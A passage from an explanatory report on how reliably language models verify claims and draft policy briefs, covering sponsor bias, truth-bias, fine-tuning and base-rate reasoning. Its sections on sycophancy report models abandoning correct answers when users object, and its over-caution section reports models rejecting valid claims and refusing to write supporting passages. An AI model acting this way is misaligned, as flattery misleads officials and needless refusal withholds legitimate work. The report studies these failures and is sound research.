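Some of this difference may be reasonable, since Russian backing could make other countries less willing to share data about cyberattacks. But an official who asked about the policy's merits wouldn't know that the sponsor had affected the score. The experiment also had no version without a sponsor, so we can't tell whether American support raised the scores or Russian support lowered them.

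Asking for a short justification also changed the scores. DeepSeek's rating of the Russian-backed policies dropped from 81.0 to 47.8, while Gemini's rose from 36.2 to 52.2. A tester who asks a model for its reasons to find the cause of an error may therefore get a different judgement from the one that contained the error.

### Plausible and confident text

A model may accept a claim because it sounds true, without checking whether the source supports it. The abstract on driver's licences, for instance, doesn't mention medical appointments or football matches. A model that accepts "licence laws helped pregnant immigrants get to medical appointments" but rejects the same sentence with "football matches" in place of "medical appointments" is relying on what seems likely.

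The legal study by Demir and Canbaz fits this explanation, because models accepted 15% of plausible additions to a court decision but only 4% of contradictions. However, the study didn't test implausible additions, so the models may instead be worse at detecting claims that are missing from the decision than claims that contradict it.

Research on truth-bias shows that models often lean towards belief, but gives less evidence about why. According to Jittham, early models classified between 67% and 99% of statements as truthful. Barkett and colleagues later found averages of 71.0% for ordinary models and 59.3% for reasoning models, though the gap varied from model to model. Jittham also found that once a user started to object, reasoning models changed their verdicts about as much as the others.

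Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. The models labelled most of the arguments truthful, and larger models had the same bias. When explaining their labels, the models often treated factual accuracy or a personal opinion as a sign of honesty.

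Those explanations suggest that plausibility is the cause, but a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones. The task may also be impossible. Velutharambath and colleagues found almost no relationship between the wording of the arguments and their writers' honesty, and every kind of model they tried performed close to chance. Prompting the language models to think step by step made them favour "deceptive" instead. This would look like a cure for truth-bias if we measured only how often the models said "truthful", but they still couldn't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

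Confident, expert-sounding prose and the label "physician" probably affect models partly through the same internal features. Some evidence for this comes from Mammen and colleagues, who wrote correct answers in both an expert's style and a casual student's style, with no job titles, and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity. When they subtracted that difference while the models answered questions on which a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy moved back towards its normal level. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size would be a useful control, because any disturbance might weaken the endorsement's effect.

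This technique, known as steering, is also a possible remedy. To be useful, it would have to preserve the benefit of correct endorsements, because a model that avoids experts' mistakes by ignoring all experts also loses their knowledge.

### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this process can reward the chatbot for agreeing even when they are wrong.

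Two early studies made this the standard explanation for sycophancy. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophantic behaviour tended to increase with model size. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found the same behaviour in several commercial assistants. They also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

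That shows a reason for models to become sycophantic, but not how much a small bias matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out the link mathematically. It uses the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

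Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model will learn a gap of about 0.41 in favour of agreement. Under the usual training objective, the effect on the chatbot is then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

Here β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its original behaviour. If it originally agreed half the time and β is 0.2, a mild preference for agreement is enough to make it agree about 88% of the time after training.

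Real answers also differ in accuracy, and people may penalise a false answer more than they reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that training increases agreement if the original model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers, and reduces agreement if they earn a lower one.

The most direct test is to compare the same model before and after preference training, with and without a stated opinion from the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after such training, but notes that those studies often couldn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training method.

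Even if preference training causes sycophancy, it may not explain over-endorsement when the user hasn't stated a view. It also can't fully explain how models treat claims. Chatbots typically go through this training, yet eight of the thirteen models that Wu and colleagues tested leaned towards rejection on both verification tasks.

#### Agreeing and giving way

A user's opinion can also have less effect than a simple challenge. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked five models whether short pieces of causal reasoning were valid. Most of the models barely changed their answers when the user argued for a flawed conclusion. But some models changed most of their answers when the user replied to every answer with something like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

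| | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

Chang describes many of these reversals as correct rejections that turned into endorsements. So a model can over-endorse because it drops its answer when doubted, even if it doesn't favour the user's side of the argument. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, was much steadier than GPT-4 Turbo or the two Claude models, but it still ended slightly less accurate than it began.

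Models also give way more easily when they don't know the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that models switched more often when their first answer was wrong. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave sycophantic answers to 8.5% of science and mathematics questions, and did so less often when it was confident or its first answer was right. Some apparent sycophancy is therefore partly a problem of ability, so better evidence or a more capable model might reduce it more than telling the model to stand firm.

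### Models that err towards caution

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not tend to accept claims when it had little evidence either way, which is evidence against a general tendency to agree. The study tested the model on 500 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, first with no sources and then as part of a system that searched for evidence.

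| Verdict | No sources | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 (20%) | 142 (28%) |
| Refuted | 133 (27%) | 334 (67%) |
| Not enough evidence | 235 (47%) | 12 (2%) |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 (7%) | 12 (2%) |

Without sources, Llama labelled nearly half the claims "not enough evidence" and only a fifth "supported". A model with no evidence often should withhold judgement, so this isn't necessarily under-endorsement, but it is hard to reconcile with a habit of agreeing. Models differ here too. Bakke and Heggelund cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, also working from memory, withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims.

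The caution almost disappeared once the system supplied some text. The text may have contained enough evidence to judge the claim, or the presence of any text may have made Llama more likely to give a verdict. The second explanation is worth testing because the original version of the system had trouble recognising when evidence was insufficient. One test would be to supply passages on the right subject that don't address the claim, and count how often the model still reaches a verdict.

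Bakke and Heggelund also asked Llama to write passages supporting or refuting each claim. It refused at least once for 94 claims (18.8%) when asked to support them, but for only 2 (0.4%) when asked to refute them. For example, it wouldn't write in support of the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

They see this as a built-in bias against certain claims, but it could equally be a sensible reluctance to write misinformation, because their own system classified two thirds of the claims as false. A tester could distinguish the two by comparing refusals to support false claims with refusals to attack true ones. A model that avoids misinformation should refuse both, while one biased against endorsement would refuse only to write in support.

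Over-caution is easier to detect when the right answers are known. Chang gave models 50 valid and 50 invalid claims about cause and effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the valid claims and 4% of the invalid ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 60% of the valid claims and none of the invalid ones, while GPT-4 Turbo judged all 100 correctly. Chang suspects that safety training taught the Claude models to refuse as a rule of thumb, but notes that this can't be confirmed without access to the models and their training records.

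### Testing the remedies

A remedy can reduce over-endorsement by making the model better at telling good claims from bad ones, or just by making it reject more of both. Either effect can be useful, but only the first improves the model's judgement. To find out which occurred, a tester runs the same claims with and without the remedy and compares how often the model endorses bad claims and how often it rejects good ones, or compares the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from those two rates.

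#### Sceptical instructions

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be sceptical. This usually makes it reject more claims, but it can also make it far too critical. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models given the role of statistical reviewer criticised every valid claim.

Chang uses scepticism more selectively. In a method called Recursive Causal Audit, the model gives an answer and its reasons. A judge that isn't given the right answer then checks whether the conclusion follows from those reasons, and whether the model has simply adopted a hint from the user. If the answer fails, the model tries again with an instruction to be "highly skeptical" and ignore all hints. After repeated failures, it must also state its assumptions and say what evidence would change its answer.

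This could help the model tell valid claims from invalid ones, because it catches cases where the model identifies a flaw and then accepts the claim anyway. Chang reports that, on questions about what would have happened in different circumstances, models moved towards both accepting more valid claims and rejecting more invalid ones. The method didn't help GPT-3.5, which couldn't produce coherent reasons to check. The judge also passes answers whose reasons are wrong but consistent.

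Chang didn't test the parts separately, so the gains may come from the extra attempts or the structured reasons rather than the sceptical instruction. Chang also warns that an overly sceptical tone can make models refuse too often. A narrower instruction is probably safer. For example, Zyskind's separate request to compare a paper with a research question led models to reject most of the wrong descriptions and keep nearly all the correct ones.

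An instruction may also wear off during a conversation. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests remedies for sycophancy over several rounds of objections and persuasion. An official who argues with a model's verdict puts it under similar pressure, so a remedy that works on the first answer also needs to be tested over several rounds.

#### Arguing the opposite case first

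Another idea is to make the model argue against a claim before judging it. Bakke and Heggelund provide an indirect test. Their system searched for evidence using passages written by Llama, so searching with a critical passage should have turned up more critical evidence.

The evidence did change. Bakke and Heggelund say about half of it was unique to each approach, but their overlap scores imply somewhat less. If the two sets were the same size, 28% to 41% of the documents in one were missing from the other.

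The verdicts hardly changed, and arguing the opposite case first neither reduced acceptance nor improved performance in this system. Starting with a critical passage did not change the share of claims in any verdict category by more than 0.8 percentage points. Starting with a supportive one moved 4% of claims from "refuted" to "supported". On the benchmark's combined score for evidence and verdicts, the critical version got 0.490, compared with 0.518 for the original system and 0.522 for a version that began with a balanced passage.

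The counter-argument might still help if the model can see it as it decides. But Adas and colleagues found that models asked to focus on one side of a question usually gave a verdict for that side, so the extra rejections might come mostly from the instruction rather than the evidence. A fair test would also ask for the counter-argument to supported claims and count how many of those claims the model then rejects.

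#### Allowing the model to abstain

An "insufficient evidence" option lets a model avoid endorsing or rejecting doubtful claims, but some models overuse it. On 100 of the harder questions in Chang's test, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that the answer depends on missing information, 92% of the time.

Chang labels this result over-endorsement in one table because GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, but declining to decide on a claim isn't the same as accepting it. The result is also hard to reconcile with another table, in which only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers hedge excessively.

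Abstention improves advice if the model abstains on the claims it would otherwise get wrong. A tester can check this by requiring the model to judge those claims too. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims and gets 8 wrong, then has to judge the other 20. If it gets 10 of those wrong, its error rate on them is 50%, compared with 10% on the first 80, so abstaining helped. If it gets only 2 wrong, the error rate is 10% for both groups, and abstaining reduced the number of answers without making them more accurate.

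#### Fine-tuning on policy briefs

Fine-tuning, or further training on specialised examples, can change a model's judgement more deeply than a prompt can. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 639 pairs of source texts and policy briefs. They started from 5.6 million policy documents, used OpenAI's o3 to pick out those that centred on a scientific paper, and had o3 rewrite them in the style of a brief. The training taught the models to write briefs and included no verification questions, but Wu and colleagues hoped that practice in staying close to a paper would carry over to such questions.

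| Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Task 16: scientific claims | Task 17: claims from older datasets | Task 18: policy implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6% → 93.3% | 54.4% → 53.2% | 85.8% → 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.9% → 97.2% | 57.4% → 57.7% | 94.3% → 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3% → 97.8% | 59.9% → 60.0% | 94.7% → 94.4% |

Llama improved a lot on Tasks 16 and 18. The Gemma models had mixed results, and all their changes are small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 3 12B, whose errors on policy implications had leaned most heavily towards acceptance, didn't become more accurate on that task.

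Wu and colleagues analyzed over-endorsement only in the thirteen original models and didn't report the direction of the errors after fine-tuning. Llama's accuracy scores are still enough to show that its over-endorsement fell. The fine-tuned model made 33 errors on Task 18, so even if every one was a false acceptance, its false positive rate was at most 9.5%, down from 18.3%. On Task 16, the same calculation gives at most 13.5%, down from 18.0%.

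It is less certain that Llama became better at distinguishing claims. Its original threshold was so low that a stricter one would have raised its accuracy even with no gain in sensitivity. By the signal detection formulas, moving the threshold to the midpoint would have given about 93% on Task 16, almost exactly what the fine-tuned model scored. On Task 18, a better threshold would have given only about 92%, so the actual score of 95.3% suggests some real improvement.

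Even that improvement may come from recognising that the reversed recommendations in Task 18 look odd, which a model trained on hundreds of briefs could do without reading the papers more carefully. Some of the gain could also come from following the answer format, since about 25 of the original model's answers seem to have contained no usable label. A tester could separate these explanations by publishing both error rates and the number of unusable answers, then running the task again without the papers. If the fine-tuned model still does well, it has learned what policy advice usually sounds like, which won't help it with a sensible recommendation that the paper doesn't support.

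## Deciding how far to rely on a model for policy advice

An official might ask a model to summarise evidence, check a claim, draft a brief or compare options. A low false positive rate in claim verification supports using the model to check claims, but it's much weaker evidence about the other uses. A model that drafts a brief chooses the claims itself, and a model that compares options can go wrong by leaving out an option.

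The same model deserves more trust in settings where most of the claims it checks are sound, or where someone will read the evidence before acting on its answer.

### A good checker can still write unsupported advice

GPT-4o accepted only 1 of the 349 reversed policy implications (0.29%) in the test by Wu and colleagues. But when they used it to write a brief on limiting oil extraction in California, the brief advised policymakers to consider "integrating supply-side policies with demand-side strategies". Wu and colleagues object that demand-side strategies are outside the study's scope.

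They don't name the study, but the details match *Equitable low-carbon transition pathways for California's oil extraction*. That paper models three ways to limit supply: an excise tax, a carbon tax, and setbacks, which ban drilling near places such as homes and schools. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Well setbacks limit California's oil supply*, setbacks on new wells bring larger health benefits than the taxes but also larger losses in workers' pay. Disadvantaged communities get more of the benefits and bear less of the losses.

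The research team recommended a combination of policies too. In emLab's *How to phase out oil extraction from California*, the team warns that setbacks on new wells are unlikely to meet the state's target of a 90% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. It suggests extending the setbacks to existing wells and adding an excise tax or carbon tax. All of these are policies that limit oil supply, the kind the team studied.

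GPT-4o's recommendation is sensible. California already tries to reduce demand for oil, for instance through fuel-economy standards and subsidies for electric vehicles, and policies on supply and demand could reinforce each other. But the study compares supply-side policies, so it doesn't show what adding demand-side measures would achieve. Someone who read the recommendation in a brief on the study would reasonably assume that the study does show this.

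Some of the other criticism of this brief seems too harsh. Wu and colleagues fault it for presenting the problem as one of transport emissions, but the paper's abstract begins with decarbonising transport. GPT-4o made a more serious mistake by leaving out the details of the 2045 target scenarios. Without them, an official might not learn that setbacks on new wells probably aren't enough.

Qwen3-8B's brief on carbon removal, which added proposals on ownership and income tax, looks somewhat better next to the experts' brief than Wu and colleagues suggest.

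| Experts' brief | Qwen3-8B's brief | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Profit caps could limit the rise in inequality, but might lead to too much or too little carbon removal. | Profit caps could make deployment fairer, but must not discourage investment. | Similar |
| Moving resources to the Global South could partly offset the rise in global inequality. | Cross-border credits or subsidies could help low-income countries, though the rich there might benefit most. | Overlapping |
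| No equivalent | Governments should consider public or cooperative ownership. | Added |
| No equivalent | Progressive income taxes could replace carbon taxes after net zero. | Added |
| The priority for now is to fund the technologies until they mature. | No equivalent | Left out |

The cross-border subsidies and the profit caps both have counterparts in the experts' brief, although Wu and colleagues count the subsidies as an invention. That leaves two clear additions. Five bullet points can't include everything in the paper, which also discusses policies to reduce inequality, so anyone checking the additions should look in the paper itself.

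The omission could do more harm than either addition. Every item on Qwen's list is about limiting inequality, which the experts expect to become a problem mainly after the world reaches net zero. A minister who read only that list might hold back money that the experts want spent now.

Checking each recommendation against the source won't reveal a missing option either. Resources' *Examining the Compatibility of Carbon Markets with Carbon Dioxide Removal* suggests separate markets for carbon removal and for ordinary emissions cuts. Neither brief lists that option, so an official comparing policies would need to look beyond them.

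The benchmark's scores suggest that checking and drafting are different skills. GPT-4o ranked fourth of thirteen models at verifying policy implications but tenth at writing full briefs, while Gemma 3 27B ranked ninth at verifying and third at writing. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.44, which could be due to chance with so few models. The writing score also covers readability and usefulness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a brief contains unsupported advice.

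This is partly because reversed advice is easy to spot, while a model that drafts freely is more likely to add reasonable ideas that the paper never tested. Instructions don't reliably prevent such additions, since Wu and colleagues report that their prompts prohibited unsupported claims.

### How many of the accepted claims are sound?

Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 18% and a false negative rate of 2%, roughly the rates of Llama 3.1 8B on scientific findings. An official gives it 1,000 claims and keeps the ones it accepts. The share of the claims kept that are supported depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all 1,000 claims that are supported.

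| Base rate | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 784 | 36 | 96% |
| 50% | 490 | 90 | 84% |
| 20% | 196 | 144 | 58% |
| 10% | 98 | 162 | 38% |

The general formula, with b as the base rate, is:

share of accepted claims that are supported = b × (1 − FNR) ÷ [b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR]

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The model's error rates are the same in every row, but its "yes" is much less reliable when most of the claims are bad. Claims from a ministry's research unit may resemble the top row, while claims from a campaign leaflet may be closer to the bottom.

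Officials rarely know the base rate, but they can estimate it by labelling a random sample of the claims. They can also estimate it from the share of claims the model accepts, using the correction for a judge's errors. If this model accepts 34% of a batch, the estimate is (0.34 − 0.18) ÷ (0.98 − 0.18), or 20%.

Even a model with a low false positive rate can pass more false claims than true ones if most of the claims it checks are false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's scores for how misleading 2,159 claims were with the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. At one cut-off, the model caught 92% of the false or mostly false claims, a false positive rate of about 8%, and recognised 52% of the true or mostly true ones. Only 201 of the claims were true or mostly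 true, so by these figures the model would pass about 105 true claims and 151 false ones.

The base rate also affects how much to trust a rejection. If 80% of an official's claims were supported and GPT-6 Astra made errors at the same rates as in its test on 495 claims, about 55% of the claims it rejected would be supported.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether a 58% or an 84% chance is good enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is supported, given the model's verdict. Let A be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim and R the cost of rejecting a supported one. Accepting the claim then has an average cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an average cost of p × R. Accepting is better when:

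(1 − p) × A < p × R

Rearranging this gives the rule:

accept if p > A ÷ (A + R)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the claim only needs to be more likely supported than not. If a wrong acceptance does four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the probability that the claim is supported has to exceed 80%. An accepted claim from the batch with a 50% base rate would just pass, at 84%, and one from the batch with a 20% base rate would fail.

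Wrongly rejecting a claim sometimes does more harm than wrongly accepting it. Suppose early test results suggest that a town's water is contaminated, and a health official asks a model whether the results support that claim. If the official wrongly accepts the claim, people needlessly boil their water for two days. If the official wrongly rejects it, people may become seriously ill. If the second mistake is nine times as harmful, the official should issue a warning whenever the chance of contamination is above 10%. The warning should still describe the contamination as possible, because a low threshold for acting doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

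How much evidence is needed depends on the proposed action as well as the claim. Replacing the town's pipes would be expensive and hard to reverse, so it would require much stronger evidence of contamination than a cheaper action that is easier to reverse.

Checking further is often better than accepting or rejecting straight away. Suppose p is 58%, a wrong acceptance would cost £400,000 and a wrong rejection £100,000. Accepting would cost £168,000 on average and rejecting £58,000, so a check that settled the question would be worth up to £58,000. Reading the relevant parts of a paper usually costs far less than that.

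These probabilities are imprecise because the error rates come from tests on other claims. If the model's real false positive rate were 25% instead of 18%, the 84% in the table would drop to just under 80%, and the accepted claim would no longer pass. When a claim's probability is that close to the threshold, it's safer to check the claim.

### Rating political claims with and without curated evidence

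Officials also need to check claims that come without a source, such as a statistic from a speech. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information".

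In one condition, the models saw only the claim and who made it, although some could search the web. In the other, they also received summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim. This table gives macro-F1, the average score across the six ratings, for five of the systems. The second column shows the results with six summaries per claim.

| | Claim only | With PolitiFact summaries |
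|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries raised scores by an average of 233%. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models' main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning about it.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right article was among the six summaries for 98% of the claims, so a model could usually answer correctly by finding the matching summary and copying its rating. Models with web search had a similar advantage, since GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. A fairer test of reasoning would give the models the evidence without the verdict.

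Stanford's own account of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, leaves out this detail and describes the 233% as a gain in accuracy. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that models are good at looking up verdicts professionals have already reached. That is useful for a claim that has been circulating for years, but not for a new one. A reader of Stanford's account could easily conclude instead that good evidence makes models reliable fact-checkers.

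The models' low scores without evidence don't mean that they rated every claim as true. The paper breaks the results down by rating only for its best and worst performers. The worst, Llama 3.2 3B without summaries, rated about 70% of all claims "mostly false", judging by its published precision and recall. It almost never answered "true", though PolitiFact had rated 639 of the claims true. It also rated the worst claims too favourably, labelling only 12% of the false ones "false" and 6% of the "pants on fire" ones "pants on fire". So this model mostly avoided the extreme ratings, which led it to under-endorse true claims and over-endorse the worst ones. It's a very small model, and the others may err differently.

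GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, clearly leaned towards rejection on its PolitiFact claims, missing nearly half of the true ones.

The models were also bad at recognising when they lacked evidence. DeVerna and colleagues report that models often gave a rating even in the few cases where the search failed to find the matching article. An official who gives a model a folder of documents should therefore test the model with a few claims that the folder doesn't cover.

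### Do people notice when the model is wrong?

A model's mistakes matter less if the person using it catches them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do, in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some also saw fact checks by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and others saw fact checks by people.

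ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other 2. It did much worse on the true headlines. It called 3 of them true and 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13.

Among participants asked whether they believed the headlines, ChatGPT's fact checks didn't significantly change how well they distinguished true from false. Human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in true ones. ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true headlines, so its verdicts may explain more of the difference between human and ChatGPT fact checks than people's attitudes to AI do.

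When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people's belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, though this result rests on only two headlines and may not generalise. The study still shows that a checker with a false positive rate of zero can mislead people by rejecting true claims.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to inspect. They showed 208 people eight claims each, along with a model's verdict on each claim, its stated certainty and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The model was right about half of the claims.

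Participants could often tell when the verdict was wrong, but they still used it 36% of the time in those cases, compared with 73% when it was right. They sent the other 27% of right verdicts for more research, which is reasonable if research costs little.

These rates show roughly how much a human reviewer might add. In the batch of 1,000 claims with a 20% base rate, the model accepted 196 supported claims and 144 unsupported ones. If a reviewer treated those verdicts as Warren and colleagues' participants did, the reviewer would accept about 144 of the supported claims and 51 of the unsupported ones. The share of accepted claims that were supported would rise from 58% to 74%, leaving about one in four unsupported.

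Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the model's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. But people who received an explanation read less of the evidence, with 55% to 57% opening every document, compared with 83% of those who received no explanation. Participants were also more likely to use a verdict when the model reported high certainty. Some treated statistics in the evidence as a sign of a good source, although they couldn't see where the documents came from.

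Officials may behave differently from paid online participants, because they may know more about the subject but have less time or less convenient access to evidence. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, which put the evidence behind links, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In pilot sessions without a time limit, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model, which may be the better approach for an important decision.

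### Judgements that a single paper can't settle

Even a model that never misread a paper could give poor policy advice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers briefs that are each based on a single paper and doesn't test how well a model combines evidence from many. They also describe its tasks as summarising evidence rather than giving prescriptive advice.

Real recommendations usually need several kinds of evidence. To judge whether a higher minimum wage would reduce overdose deaths, an official would need studies of wages and employment as well as the overdose study, and would have to decide how much weight to give each. The results on medical reviews suggest that models are worse at weighing several studies together than at checking single findings.

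Evidence also can't settle disagreements about values. The California study can estimate how much setbacks would improve health and how much pay oil workers would lose, but not how much lost pay is acceptable in return for cleaner air. A model's recommendation of setbacks depends on a judgement about that trade-off, which its answer may not include.

A model's advice may also be politically infeasible. Wu and colleagues print two briefs on a study of fossil fuel subsidies, one by experts and one by Gemma 3 12B. The experts warn that attempts to remove these subsidies fail more than 90% of the time and that price reforms are fragile. They advise governments to look for other ways to reduce demand for subsidised fuel, such as public transport. Gemma's brief includes some of the same alternatives, but also recommends prioritising reforms such as floating fuel prices "even if initially less popular".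 A policy that voters won't tolerate may not last long enough to do any good, and someone checking the recommendation against a passage in the paper could easily miss that risk.

### Checking one recommendation

For a recommendation that matters, an official could use this procedure:

1. Write the recommendation as one sentence and list the claims that must be true for it to work. Include the claim that the policy would cause the benefit.
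2. Read the relevant parts of the source before looking at the model's verdict or explanation.
3. Give a model each claim and the source in a new request, without revealing who supports the policy. Ask whether the source fully supports the claim, then ask the opposite question.
4. Look for limitations, conflicting studies and alternative policies that the draft leaves out.
5. Separate the value judgements and questions of feasibility, and give them to the person responsible for the decision.
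6. Compare the cost of wrongly accepting the recommendation with the cost of wrongly rejecting it, then decide whether to accept it, drop it or get more evidence.

Here is how it might work for GPT-4o's suggestion that California combine limits on oil supply with measures to reduce demand.

| Claim behind the recommendation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setbacks on new wells would bring larger health benefits than the taxes. | Supported | The study projects this, although the result depends on its models. |
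| Setbacks on new wells probably won't meet the 2045 target. | Supported | In the team's projections, even one-mile setbacks may fall short. |
| Adding demand-side measures would close the gap. | Unproven | The study compares only supply-side policies. |
| The benefits of setbacks are worth the workers' lost pay. | Value judgement | The study can estimate both, but can't decide how to weigh them. |

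The official could then replace the recommendation with one closer to the evidence: "Setbacks on new wells are unlikely to meet the 2045 target on their own. California should consider extending them to existing wells and adding an excise or carbon tax, with support for workers who lose pay. We need separate evidence on how much demand-side measures would add."
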